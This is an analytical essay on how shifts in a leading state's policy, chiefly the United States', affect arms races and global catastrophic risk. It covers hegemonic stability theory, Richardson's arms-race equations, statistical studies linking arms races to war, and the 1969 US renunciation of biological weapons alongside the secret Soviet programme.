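# How a leading state's policy shifts affect international arms races and global catastrophic risk

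## The claim that a leading democracy holds arms races back

The United States has been the world's most powerful state since 1945. It has promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia, worked to stop other countries from building nuclear weapons, and helped write many arms control treaties. Many scholars infer that US power limits military competition elsewhere, and that dangers grow when US policy changes. In 2016 some writers on catastrophic risk applied that reasoning to the election of Donald Trump. Other scholars think US power is a large part of why rivals arm.

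A leading state is the most powerful state of its time, as Britain was for much of the nineteenth century and the United States has been since 1945. An arms race is a competitive build-up in which rivals increase or improve their weapons partly in response to one another. States also arm for prestige, for their own industries or against a third state, so two states can build weapons side by side without racing. Global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills about a tenth of humanity or does comparable damage. A tenth of today's population is roughly 800 million people, about ten times the death toll of the Second World War. Most arms races come nowhere near causing such a catastrophe. They affect this risk when they enlarge nuclear arsenals, shorten the time leaders have to decide in a crisis, or push states to develop weapons that nobody knows how to control.

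### Hegemonic stability theory

The scholarly form of the claim began in economics. Cohen (2008), in *A Really Big Question*, traces it to the economist Charles Kindleberger, who published a history of the Great Depression in 1973. Kindleberger argued that the slump went so deep because Britain could no longer steady the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. A stabilising country had to keep its market open to imports, lend abroad when times were bad, and supply cash in a crisis. Kindleberger wrote that for the world economy to be stable, "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer". The political scientist Robert Keohane later named this idea hegemonic stability theory. It holds that international cooperation is most reliable when one dominant state, or hegemon, supplies and enforces it.

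In Kindleberger's diagnosis, Britain lacked the power to lead, while the United States had the power but chose not to use it. Most of the later debate was about power, but the American failure is the relevant one for studying policy shifts because it was a choice.

The argument that stability takes a dominant state starts from Kindleberger's view of stability as a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from it and one country's use leaves no less for the rest. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, explain why a world of small and medium-sized states supplies too little of it. Each state knows that its own contribution barely changes the outcome, so each waits for the others to contribute. Suppose a measure costs 10 units and brings the world 20. With twenty equal states, each gains 1, so none will spend 10. If one state receives 60 per cent of the benefit, it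 gains 12, so it spends the 10 by itself, and the others get the remaining 8 for nothing.

In this account, the dominant state is generous, or at least its self-interest happens to suit everyone. According to Cohen, the political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner thought instead that a dominant state builds an international order for its own benefit, and may force markets open or threaten to cut off trade to make others share the cost. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, called these two strands "benevolent" and "coercive". They lead to different expectations about what happens when the leader steps back. Everyone loses if the leader was supplying something they all wanted, but if it was holding others to terms that suited it, some of them will be relieved and a few will start doing what it had prevented.

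The theory does not fit the historical record well. In Krasner's own study of trade from 1820 to the 1970s, it explained only three of the six periods, and Cohen reports that the economist Barry Eichengreen found evidence on both sides in the history of monetary systems. Its proponents had also predicted that declining US power would bring instability. According to Webb and Krasner, US output fell from 58 per cent of the industrial democracies' total in 1953 to 40 per cent in 1970 and then stayed there, while world trade kept growing faster than output. This counts against the prediction, but it is a weak test of the theory because the decline stopped while the United States was still well ahead.

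The logic also has a gap, because public goods don't require a single provider. If the dominant state's share of the benefit in the example falls to 30 per cent while two other states rise to 30 per cent each, none will pay 10 alone to gain 6. The three can still split the cost, at a little over 3 each, if each makes its payment conditional on the others'. They can also fund a further measure that costs 15 and brings 20, which the old hegemon would have refused because its share was worth only 12. This simplified example gives the intuition behind Snidal's conclusion that a hegemon's decline can leave the world with more cooperation and a fairer division of it. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, thought Snidal's own defence of this conclusion ill-founded and built a different model that supports it.

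Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that regimes, the shared rules and expectations that govern an area of international relations, are easier to maintain than to create. A dominant state may be needed to set one up but matter much less afterwards. If this is right, a treaty could survive US withdrawal.

Gowa defends the theory in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* (online 2011), arguing that its critics overstate their case. The assumptions they attack reflect real obstacles, since each state's best move depends on what the others do, and states know different things. Three powers that distrust one another may never reach the bargain in the example above. Gowa thinks the theory's worst flaw is that it neglects politics among states that have no authority above them. This omission would matter more in the study of weapons than in trade, because such politics is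 nearly the whole subject there.

### Inhibition: the theory applied to nuclear weapons

Military restraint is a public good only in some cases. When two great powers limit their missiles, the leading state is one of the competitors and is bargaining for its own advantage. Stopping additional countries from acquiring nuclear weapons comes closer to what economists mean by a public good. In *The End of Inhibition?*, Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) describe nonproliferation as a good that the strongest state has the most reason to supply. They argue that its interests are closest to those of the system as a whole, and that it has the most to lose because it can send forces anywhere and each new nuclear state limits that freedom.

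The historian Francis Gavin gives the fullest account of this policy in *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015). He argues that the United States has gone to extraordinary lengths since the start of the nuclear age to slow, halt and reverse the spread of nuclear weapons, and to limit the damage where it failed. His term "inhibition" covers treaties, alliances, security guarantees, sanctions and preventive military action. Historians usually study these measures separately, but Gavin treats them as a single policy that Washington applied to friends and enemies alike. He ranks it as a third pillar of US strategy, beside containing the Soviet Union and promoting open economies.

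In a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk*, Gavin says the aim was to stem the "power-equalizing effects of nuclear weapons" and preserve US dominance. Global security was a by-product. This argument applies the coercive version of the theory, developed for trade, to nuclear weapons.

Anderson and colleagues credit US pressure or persuasion with ending nuclear programmes in West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan, and with getting Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to give up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union. They also accept that getting the bomb is rare and has many causes, of which US policy is only one. The small number of nuclear states is therefore consistent with Gavin's account but does not prove it.

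Historians raise sharper doubts in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017). Leopoldo Nuti points out that in the late 1950s Washington was sharing nuclear weapons with its European allies, to the point where US control over some of the weapons became dangerously weak. He thinks the turn to strict nonproliferation in the 1960s came mainly from the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike American cities, which made loose control too risky. Nonproliferation became a lower priority again whenever something more urgent came up. Hal Brands quotes Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, saying of Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being".

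The same forum discusses work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty held because Washington and Moscow colluded to enforce it, each policing its own side. If they are right, two rivals acting together created the most important restraint on the spread of nuclear weapons. That history fits Keohane's and Snidal's small group better than Kindleberger's single stabiliser.

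### Dominance as a cause of arms races

Gavin's *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) acknowledges that inhibition had drawbacks. The United States has faced almost no threat of invasion since its Civil War, yet it has spent far more on nuclear weapons than any other country. This is largely because of extended deterrence, the promise to defend an ally, if necessary with nuclear weapons. A promise to risk American cities for West Berlin is hard to believe, but it becomes more credible if the United States can destroy many of the enemy's missiles before launch. Washington therefore kept buying accurate, fast and stealthy weapons and the means to track Soviet submarines, even after it had accepted rough equality in numbers. Soviet leaders noticed and, despite strenuous efforts of their own, were unsure that they could keep a force able to survive a first strike and hit back.

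So the arsenal that helped to keep West Germany from building a bomb gave Moscow a reason to build more bombs of its own. This is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Presidents did stop short of seeking a full first-strike force. Gavin finds promise in the idea of "optimum instability" from the analysts Glenn Kent and David Thaler. It means enough of a threat to deter Moscow from starting a crisis, but too little to make a crisis run out of control. It is unclear whether anybody could create that level of threat deliberately.

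In what scholars of international politics call balancing, states arm or ally with one another against the strongest state. On this view, American pre-eminence creates competitors, and a smaller US role would calm them. Brooks, Ikenberry and Wohlforth disagree in *Don't Come Home, America* (2013), though they concede that most scholars writing on US strategy at the time favoured pulling back. In a passage quoted in the Cato Institute's *Security Threats in Contemporary World Politics*, they write that American reassurance and deterrence "lowers security competition in the world's key regions". Brooks and Wohlforth developed the case in a later book, *America Abroad*. According to E-International Relations' *Review* of the book, they hold that US protection let allies do without nuclear weapons and arms races against their neighbours. A critic in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 10-11* answers that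 unrivalled power after the Cold War tempted Washington into reckless adventures.

Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides draw on evidence from different countries. Brooks and colleagues' best evidence comes from allies such as Japan and Germany, while the balancers' comes from rivals. Both sides can be right. If they are, the overall effect of US power on catastrophic risk depends on whether an arms race between nuclear superpowers is more dangerous than one among several newly nuclear middle powers, and general theory cannot settle that.

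### Is the United States leaving anyway?

Hugh White, an emeritus professor of strategic studies at the Australian National University, questions how much American choices matter. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, recorded in May 2025, he argued that US leadership is ending because its burdens now outweigh its value to Americans. In the 1990s those burdens seemed light because no great power was contesting US leadership and people had stopped thinking about nuclear war. Since then, China's economy has overtaken America's when measured by purchasing power, and Russia has shown in Ukraine that it can make nuclear threats close to home that Washington will not match. White estimates that keeping the lead in Asia might take defence spending of 7 to 9 per cent of national income and a convincing readiness to fight a nuclear war with China.

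White says that no recent president has been willing to do what maintaining the US position in Asia would require. Barack Obama and Joe Biden promised to maintain it while the military balance shifted against the United States, and Trump is speeding up a change that was already coming. A more traditional successor would face the same burdens, and rivals could wait for a less committed president. White regrets this and has called a US-led order probably the best of all possible worlds, but he considers escalating rivalry between nuclear powers worse than a world with several great powers.

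Anderson and colleagues reach a similar view of nonproliferation through a different argument, which puts more weight on American domestic politics. The US Senate approved the START treaty, which cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, with 93 votes in 1992, but the New START treaty received only 71 in 2010. Foreign governments can see that the next president may not keep the current one's promises. Anderson and colleagues think no single administration can reverse the broad decline in US influence over nuclear decisions.

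Events since the interview fit White's description. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US research group, interprets the latest US security and defence strategies as essentially repudiating earlier support for a rules-based order and making allies responsible for most of their own security. But the Trump administration wrote both strategies, so they cannot show whether a different president would end up in much the same place, which is White's boldest claim. That claim depends on a judgement about what American voters will accept, and voters accepted very heavy burdens during the Cold War once their leaders had explained the reasons.

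White's argument also makes it harder to assign blame. If China's rise drives the United States to pull back, American withdrawal and Chinese arming will appear together even if neither caused the other.

### Four ways a policy shift reaches other states

A change in US policy can affect foreign arsenals only by altering something that other governments care about, and there are four main candidates.

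One reason rivals build weapons is the threat they face. New US weapons, or existing ones moved closer, can make a rival fear for its own forces, as Soviet leaders did. US restraint can ease that fear if the rival believes the restraint is real.

Another reason for restraint is American protection. Allies that rely on the United States may seek their own weapons when its promise to defend them weakens. Brands asks how much of West Germany's and South Korea's restraint came from that promise and how much from the American troops stationed there. The distinction matters because a president can quickly cast doubt on the promise without withdrawing the troops.

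A leading state's policy also changes the rules that bind other states. When it leaves an agreement, its partners may lose a legal limit, a way to check on each other, or just the expectation that concessions will bring lasting benefits. Keohane's argument gives some reason to expect that the remaining members will often keep cooperating without the leading state.

The fourth is the technology they can get. A supplier's influence here depends on having few competitors. Anderson and colleagues report that when the United States negotiated a nuclear cooperation agreement with Vietnam in 2014, it wanted a binding promise not to enrich uranium, a step that can lead to a bomb. It settled for a non-binding statement because Japan and Russia were ready to sell reactors on easier terms.

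A single decision can work through several of these mechanisms at once, and in opposite directions. If the US brought its forces home from Asia, it would reduce both the threat to China and the protection of Japan. That might slow a Chinese build-up and start a Japanese one, so readers learn very little from a bare statement that US withdrawal "causes" or "prevents" arms races.

### How to tell whether the shift mattered

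Four checks help to separate a response from a coincidence.

The order of events is the first thing to check because it is the easiest. A build-up that was under way before the US decision cannot have begun because of it, unless the other government expected the decision. The decision may still have made the build-up faster or larger.

The motives that leaders gave are weaker evidence than they seem. *Rethinking the Bomb* warns that officials' public statements on nuclear matters are often signals to particular audiences, and that presidents contradict themselves or vent even in secret records. A government that wanted the weapon anyway also has reason to blame a rival. Reasons that officials gave one another in private before the decision are stronger evidence than those they announced afterwards.

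Lead times are hard-to-fake evidence of whether a weapon was a response to a policy change. Major weapons take years to design, test and build, and Brands notes that the ability to deliver a nuclear weapon can lag several years behind a first test. If a new missile enters service eighteen months after a treaty collapses, the state ordered it while the treaty was still in force. It is easy to mistake such a missile for a response to the collapse. It is just as easy to miss a real response, because it may take a decade to appear and people may have forgotten what prompted it.

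The final question is what would have happened if the leading state had not changed its policy. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so the best substitutes are the earlier trend, the behaviour of similar states that the shift did not affect, and a careful assessment of whether other causes would have been enough to produce the same outcome. White's argument raises a similar question about the leading state itself, which is whether another president would have adopted the same policy. If any president would have, it makes little sense to blame the policy on one of them.

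China's naval build-up, as White describes it, shows what the checks can and cannot establish. White judges that the United States could have beaten China within a week in the confrontation of March 1996. China's air and naval forces grew quickly from then on. This timing counts against the idea that an American retreat invited the build-up, since US superiority was close to its height when the build-up began. White says China concentrated on the forces it needed to counter the US position in the western Pacific, which fits balancing, although this is an outside analyst's reading of Chinese motives. The growth went on for decades, far too long to be a reaction to any one president. It remains unclear how China would have armed under a different US policy. Its economy was growing so quickly that it would probably have paid for a much bigger navy whatever Washington did, but US policy may have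 changed the kind of navy it built.

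## How one state's weapons change another's: models and statistics

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of the security dilemma, which can push states into arming against one another even if none of them wants a war. People can bar their windows or move to a safer street without alarming their neighbors, but states rarely have such harmless options. Britain before the First World War needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy able to do that could also raid coasts and cut off colonies. When Germany built a fleet, British ministers saw it as aimed at Britain. Jervis thinks they were right but overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies were to the Royal Navy.

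The security dilemma is milder when territory is easier to hold than to take. A state can then offset a rival's build-up with a smaller one of its own, and any further reactions shrink until both sides stop. When attack is easier, Jervis expects quick and strong reactions, and in a crisis each side also has a reason to strike first.

It also helps if governments can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, because a state can then protect itself without threatening anyone. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about rival railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author thought a British line would bring a "defensive advantage" and a Russian line an "offensive advantage". If both countries built, Britain would spend a lot of money and be no better off. He recommended building without mentioning the possibility that neither side would build.

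Nuclear weapons complicate these labels. Neither superpower could protect its cities during the Cold War, so each relied on being able to retaliate. Missiles that can hit only cities leave the other side able to retaliate, but missiles accurate enough to destroy other missiles in their silos threaten that ability, as can missile defenses.

Jervis argues that a state able to survive a surprise attack or a broken agreement can wait, and need not match every weapon a rival builds. That should make restraint easier for the United States than for most countries. But if a state is safe because it is stronger than everyone else, its strength also worries the others. Jervis does not think reassurance always works, either. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, and their policy helped to destroy Europe.

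### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began working on a mathematical version of this process while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews the result, which is a pair of equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x is the leading state's level of arms and y is its rival's. The left side of each equation is how fast that state's level is rising or falling.

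- **ky** is the leading state's reaction to its rival. The reaction coefficient k says how much it adds for each unit the rival has.
- **−ax** is what Richardson called fatigue. The more arms a state already has, the more their cost holds it back.
- **g** is "grievance", which covers every reason to arm that does not depend on the rival's weapons, such as ambition, an old quarrel or a powerful arms industry.

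The terms lx, −by and h do the same jobs for the rival.

Arms levels stop changing when both right-hand sides equal zero. The two states reach that point only if their reactions to each other shrink with each round. If the leading state permanently adds one unit, the rival eventually adds l/b units in reply, and the leading state responds with k/a times that amount. The reactions therefore shrink if (k/a) × (l/b) is less than 1, or equivalently if ab exceeds kl. If kl exceeds ab, each round is larger than the last and the build-up continues without limit in the model. This condition expresses Jervis's point about shrinking reactions mathematically.

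Suppose a and b are both 1, k and l are both 0.5, and g and h are both 10. Each state then wants 10 units for its own reasons plus half of what the other has, so both settle at 20 units.

Now suppose a new government in the leading state wants more weapons for reasons of its own, so that g rises from 10 to 16. The leading state adds 6 units, the rival responds with 3, the leading state responds with 1.5, and so on, until the leading state settles at 28 and the rival at 24. The rival has added 4 units although its own motives have not changed, and 2 of the leading state's 8 extra units are a response to the rival's buildup.

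If the leading state instead holds itself at 12, the rival settles at 16, giving up 4 units in response to a cut of 8. The rival is now ahead, so critics in the leading state can say with some justification that it did not match their country's restraint. But the rival still has fewer weapons than it would have had without the cut. Even if the leading state disarmed completely, the rival would keep 10.

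If l is zero, the rival stays at 10 whether the leading state shows restraint or builds up. Much of the argument over US policy shifts is about the size of l, although a shift can also change h, for instance if leaving a treaty gives the rival a new grievance.

Smith notes that three states can be unstable together even if every pair of them is stable. Suppose each state has a fatigue term of 1 and reacts to each of the other two with a coefficient of 0.6. Any pair is stable on its own because the product of their reaction coefficients is 0.36, which is below 1. But when both of its rivals add a unit, each state adds 1.2, so all three arsenals grow without limit. China's growing arsenal makes this case more relevant than it was when Washington and Moscow had nearly all the world's nuclear weapons.

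Richardson said his equations describe only "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Smith criticizes them as vague. Richardson never settled whether x stands for money, warheads or hostility, and the "fatigue" term could just as well measure how slowly a bureaucracy moves. This vagueness lets researchers apply the model almost anywhere, but makes it hard to prove wrong.

### Tests on US and Soviet arms

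Richardson compared his model with the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, as the model predicts when kl exceeds ab, and he took this as support. Smith explains that this support is weak because the same curve could come from two countries that ignore each other but each have a strong arms lobby, or from two countries arming against a third.

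A better test is whether one state's past spending helps predict the other's future spending, after controlling for the other's own past spending. *Arms Race Modeling* applied this kind of test to twelve pairs of countries that scholars commonly describe as racing. In most pairs, each country's spending was independent of the other's.

The model did no better with the superpowers. RAND's *Defense budget interactions revisited* (1977) returned to an existing model of US, Soviet and Chinese defence budgets after the CIA had revised its estimates of Soviet spending. It tried two statistical methods, but neither gave estimates useful for choosing a US strategy, and RAND doubted that the model described the world well. Smith concludes that there is limited evidence for stable Richardson-type equations in data collected over time. India and Pakistan looked like one of the better cases because their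 spending fitted an action-reaction pattern from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both went nuclear.

These failures show that military budgets seldom move together in a steady, mechanical way, but they are much weaker evidence about particular weapons. A country can answer new bombers with air defences without changing its total budget, and it may take ten years to do so. The Soviet figures were also outside estimates. Smith adds that researchers can choose among so many measures, time lags and control variables that they can often keep trying combinations until they find the result they expected. RAND suggested studying specific areas of the military competition instead of whole budgets, which seems right for judging a policy shift too.

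### Wohlstetter's challenge

The best-known attack on the action-reaction account came from the American nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter. His *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974) found that US defence secretaries had usually underestimated future Soviet forces. Many critics of US policy believed that American planners always overestimated those forces, built enough to meet the imagined threat, and so pushed Moscow into building more. Wohlstetter examined 51 forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that the secretaries had made between 1962 and 1971. The middle of the forecast range was too high in only 2 cases, and even the top of the range reached the true number in only 9. The Soviet force of intercontinental missiles grew, on average, three times as much as the middle forecasts implied.

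Wohlstetter (1974), in *Rivals, But No "Race"*, also found that US spending on strategic forces, meaning long-range nuclear weapons and defences against them, fell from over $19 billion in the peak years around 1960 to $6.77 billion in 1974, adjusted for inflation. The total explosive power of these forces had once been two and a half times its 1972 level. He concluded that there could be no race "between parties moving in quite different directions", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*.

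Some of this depends on what one counts. Wohlstetter's own figures show that the number of US offensive warheads rose by about half from 1958–60 to 1972, while their average explosive yield fell by more than three quarters. He had good reasons not to treat all warheads as equal, but a Soviet planner might have cared a lot about the extra ones.

Wohlstetter's finding about forecasts also applies to a particular period. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was adding about 500 warheads a year to its intercontinental missiles, and some US intelligence projections put the total at 14,000 by the mid-1980s. Americans began to worry about a "window of vulnerability", in which a Soviet first strike could destroy most US land-based missiles. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), that window never existed, because the United States had seriously overestimated what the Soviet missiles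 could do. So Washington underestimated Soviet numbers in the 1960s and overestimated Soviet capabilities in the 1970s. This fits Wohlstetter's stated view that officials sometimes overestimate, sometimes underestimate and sometimes get it right.

The opposite trends are weaker evidence than Wohlstetter thought, because two states' arms can move in opposite directions even while each state is reacting to the other. In the worked example above, if the leading state starts at 30 and the rival at 10, the leading state's arms fall and the rival's rise until both reach 20. The Soviet Union started the 1960s well behind, so its build-up could have been a delayed reaction to a lead that the United States was by then allowing to shrink. Wohlstetter's evidence is strong against a runaway spiral, but it doesn't rule out the milder kind of reaction.

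I think his more lasting argument concerns cost.

A 1958 study by the National Planning Association imagined the Soviet Union building 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and the West then building half a million to destroy those. At prices then current, the Western missiles would have cost more than the US national income. Governments want things besides missiles, so they stop long before that point. A large threat can even discourage a response. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara decided against a heavy missile defence of American cities in the 1960s because the Soviet Union could build enough missiles to overcome it. In Richardson's terms, the reaction coefficient differs between weapons and may be negative for some.

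NIPP (2021), a study from the hawkish National Institute for Public Policy, renews the challenge, arguing that the United States has not been the main driver of arms races and that others have not matched its restraint in nuclear weapons. The stockpile totals in Caughley (2025), in *Racing Towards Risk*, give this some support. The US stockpile peaked at 31,000 weapons in 1967, while the Soviet one kept growing until 1986, when it reached an estimated 40,000. But a rival can fail to match a cut and still build less than it would have built without one, as in the example where it settles at 16. To show that restraint had no effect, one would need to know how many weapons the Soviet Union would have built if the US stockpile had kept growing.

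### Explanations from inside the state

Some scholars think states arm mainly for internal reasons, rather than in reaction to their rivals. Smith cites Dieter Senghaas, who argued that the histories of individual weapons make the action-reaction account highly dubious, and that states arm mainly to meet the demands of their own armaments policies. Wohlstetter quotes Congressman Les Aspin, who said more bluntly that the Pentagon's real competition was between the Army and the Navy and never with the Soviet Union.

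Wohlstetter agreed that bureaucracies matter a great deal, but he saw no reason to expect them to make arsenals grow. Other departments want the same money, some officials have the job of cutting budgets, and large organisations tend to resist new things. His figures support his view, since the US armed services competed just as hard in the years when strategic spending fell.

Domestic and foreign causes are also hard to separate. A navy that wants a new submarine will point to its rival's submarines, and this argument is more persuasive if the rival has recently built some. The navy already wanted the submarine, but the rival's construction may have determined whether it got the money. It therefore helps to ask who wanted a weapon before the leading state changed its policy, and whether the change helped them get it.

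### Do arms races lead to war?

Lord Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, later wrote that "Great armaments lead inevitably to war". The peacemakers of 1919 largely agreed and made disarmament an aim of the League of Nations. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* points out that the 1930s seemed to show the opposite, because Britain, France and the United States had failed to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan. Two wars are too few to settle whether arms races cause war, so political scientists turned to larger samples.

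Michael Wallace published the most striking result in 1979. For each of 99 disputes, he multiplied the two sides' rates of arms growth to measure whether both had been arming quickly beforehand. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71.

Paul Diehl tried to reproduce this result in 1983 but found no clear relationship between arms races and war. In serious disputes among major powers from 1816 to 1970, only 25 per cent of those that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and almost 77 per cent of the wars had no such build-up before them.

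Miller (2025) explains much of the gap between the two. Wallace split the world wars into pairs of countries, so one war could count many times. He included the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945 as one such pair, although the war had been going on for years. His measure probably also picked up cases in which only one side was arming, and he never published the underlying data.

Susan Sample then tested several measures of arms races on several sets of disputes. Her 1997 article, *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, reports a positive and significant link between arms races and escalation to war for every combination, and removing the contested world war cases made little difference. In one comparison, 26 per cent of disputes that followed an arms race became wars (14 of 53), against 8 per cent of the rest. Miller finds a similar pattern in newer data on 2,324 confrontations between rival states.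 War followed 21 per cent of the confrontations that came after a mutual build-up and 8 per cent of the others, although Miller warns that the measure of build-ups is still provisional.

Confrontations that followed an arms race were about 2.6 to 3.2 times as likely as others to end in war, but most did not. Arms races also account for few of the wars in Miller's data, since 180 of the 200 occurred without a mutual build-up.

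It is much less clear that the arms caused the wars. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers still had to find out whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. Two countries that claim the same province have a reason to arm and to fight, and might have fought with the weapons they already had. Governments also arm because they expect a war. All of these studies start from confrontations that took place, so they leave out any build-up that deterred a rival from starting one. Such omissions would make arms races look more dangerous than they are.

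A formal model by the political scientist James Fearon suggests why individual cases may differ greatly from the average. Similar states may build weapons until neither could gain by attacking, or they may fight at the outset because building that many would cost too much. Peace is more likely when defence has the advantage and neither side badly wants the other's territory. When the rivals differ in size or ambition, as when a leading state faces a smaller but growing challenger, a race can end in peace or war.

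Nuclear wars matter most for global catastrophic risk, but statistics provide almost no evidence about them. Caughley observes that nuclear arms races have not led inexorably to nuclear war. However, there have been only a handful of these races, and the record could look the same even if each had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster. A race can also do harm without anyone choosing war. Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* lists accidents and the spread of dangerous technology alongside war as ways great-power competition could lead to catastrophe. According to the report, the overall effect is likely to be bad, but it is unclear how large the separate effects are and, for some of them, whether they raise or lower the risk.

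Caughley reports the view, based on the experience of India and Pakistan, that a nuclear build-up is most dangerous in its early stages. Washington and Moscow improved their direct communications only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and India and Pakistan had a crisis over Kashmir soon after developing nuclear weapons. If that view is right, a policy shift that starts a new nuclear rivalry could be more dangerous than one that adds the same number of weapons to an existing rivalry.

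## When the United States stopped first: biological weapons in 1969, nuclear cuts and testing from 1991

Unilateral restraint means giving up or limiting a weapon without first getting rivals to do the same. If the Soviet Union armed partly because the United States did, American restraint should have left it with fewer weapons than it would otherwise have had. The United States tried such restraint with biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. The Soviet Union did withdraw thousands of nuclear warheads, and scrapped most of them, after the United States limited its short-range nuclear weapons in 1991.

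### Nixon's decision and the 1972 convention

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme, destroy its stocks and keep only defensive research, such as work on vaccines. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

Nixon said in his statement that biological weapons have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". His advisers also doubted that they were much use. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, depend on the wind and can infect the army that releases them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Biological weapons are also cheap, so poorer countries could copy what a rich one develops. Domestic politics mattered too, as the administration faced criticism for using tear gas and herbicides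 in Vietnam, and in 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army site in Utah that was testing nerve agent.

Nixon gave up biological weapons, which his own government did not much want. This made his choice easier, but it also gave Moscow little reason to see the decision as a sacrifice that deserved one in return.

A treaty followed, as *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes. Britain proposed banning biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which negotiators had until then always treated together. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971. The two superpowers settled the final text, dropping the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire,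 keep or transfer biological weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto and Russia has one now.

### The secret Soviet expansion

At the end of 1971, while diplomats were finishing the treaty, the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of its own country's programme. Part of the expansion went to Biopreparat, a new and supposedly civilian organisation. The programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities across Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the standard history, puts the workforce at 65,000.

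In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) writes that the programme aimed to use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more useful for war than natural ones. By 1990 it had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them, though Leitenberg notes that the stockpiles still held only unmodified strains. At least seven or eight plants were ready to begin making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. The aircraft and bombs could reach no part of the United States except Alaska, so he concludes that the targets would have been in Europe and China.

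In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials were soon suspicious, but the convention gave them no right to inspect the plant.

Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, which limited the outbreak. The Soviet programme also worked on plague, which does spread. Zilinskas recounts that in 1937 a Soviet scientist, Abram Berlin, infected himself with plague during vaccine research and travelled to Moscow before he had symptoms. He infected two other people, and all three died before the health authorities contained the disease. A programme like this can threaten people far away even if the state never uses the weapons.

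In late October 1989 the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain and exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to close it. Gorbachev knew about the programme but denied that it existed. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes internal documents in which Soviet leaders debated how to handle the cover-up.

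In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted under American pressure that the offensive programme had continued until March of that year. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the officials who had run it, but they kept their jobs. Russia agreed that September to give Britain and the United States access to its military biological sites, then let the talks drag on until they ended in 1996. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

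### Why Moscow did the opposite

The Soviet biological weapons programme began in 1928, when, Leitenberg points out, no other country had one and neither Germany nor the United States was an enemy. Zilinskas traces the early interest to Russia's experience of disease, which had devastated its armies in three wars. Between 1918 and 1922 there were 20 to 30 million cases of typhus alone. American policy therefore cannot explain why the programme began, though it might explain why it grew so much after 1971.

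One explanation is that Soviet leaders did not believe the United States had stopped, and some American officials gave them reason to doubt it. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Moscow false information to mislead Soviet weapons scientists. They continued after Nixon's announcement, using a double agent to claim that the United States still had a secret offensive programme. The White House's national security staff and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of that year. The timing fits this explanation, because the Central Committee approved the expansion a few months later.

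Leitenberg and Zilinskas took this possibility seriously in their 2012 history of the programme, writing that Soviet officials appeared to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the United States was doing so, as Bangor Daily News (2012) reports. In 2014, however, Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. He relied on interviews with former Soviet officials and weapons scientists, and on Central Committee papers that never mention the deception. The papers are weak evidence because they date from 1986 to 1992. The two judgements are compatible if the deception led to more anthrax but not to the programme as a whole. Soviet intelligence never found a possible site for the supposed American programme, yet the Soviet programme continued for two decades.

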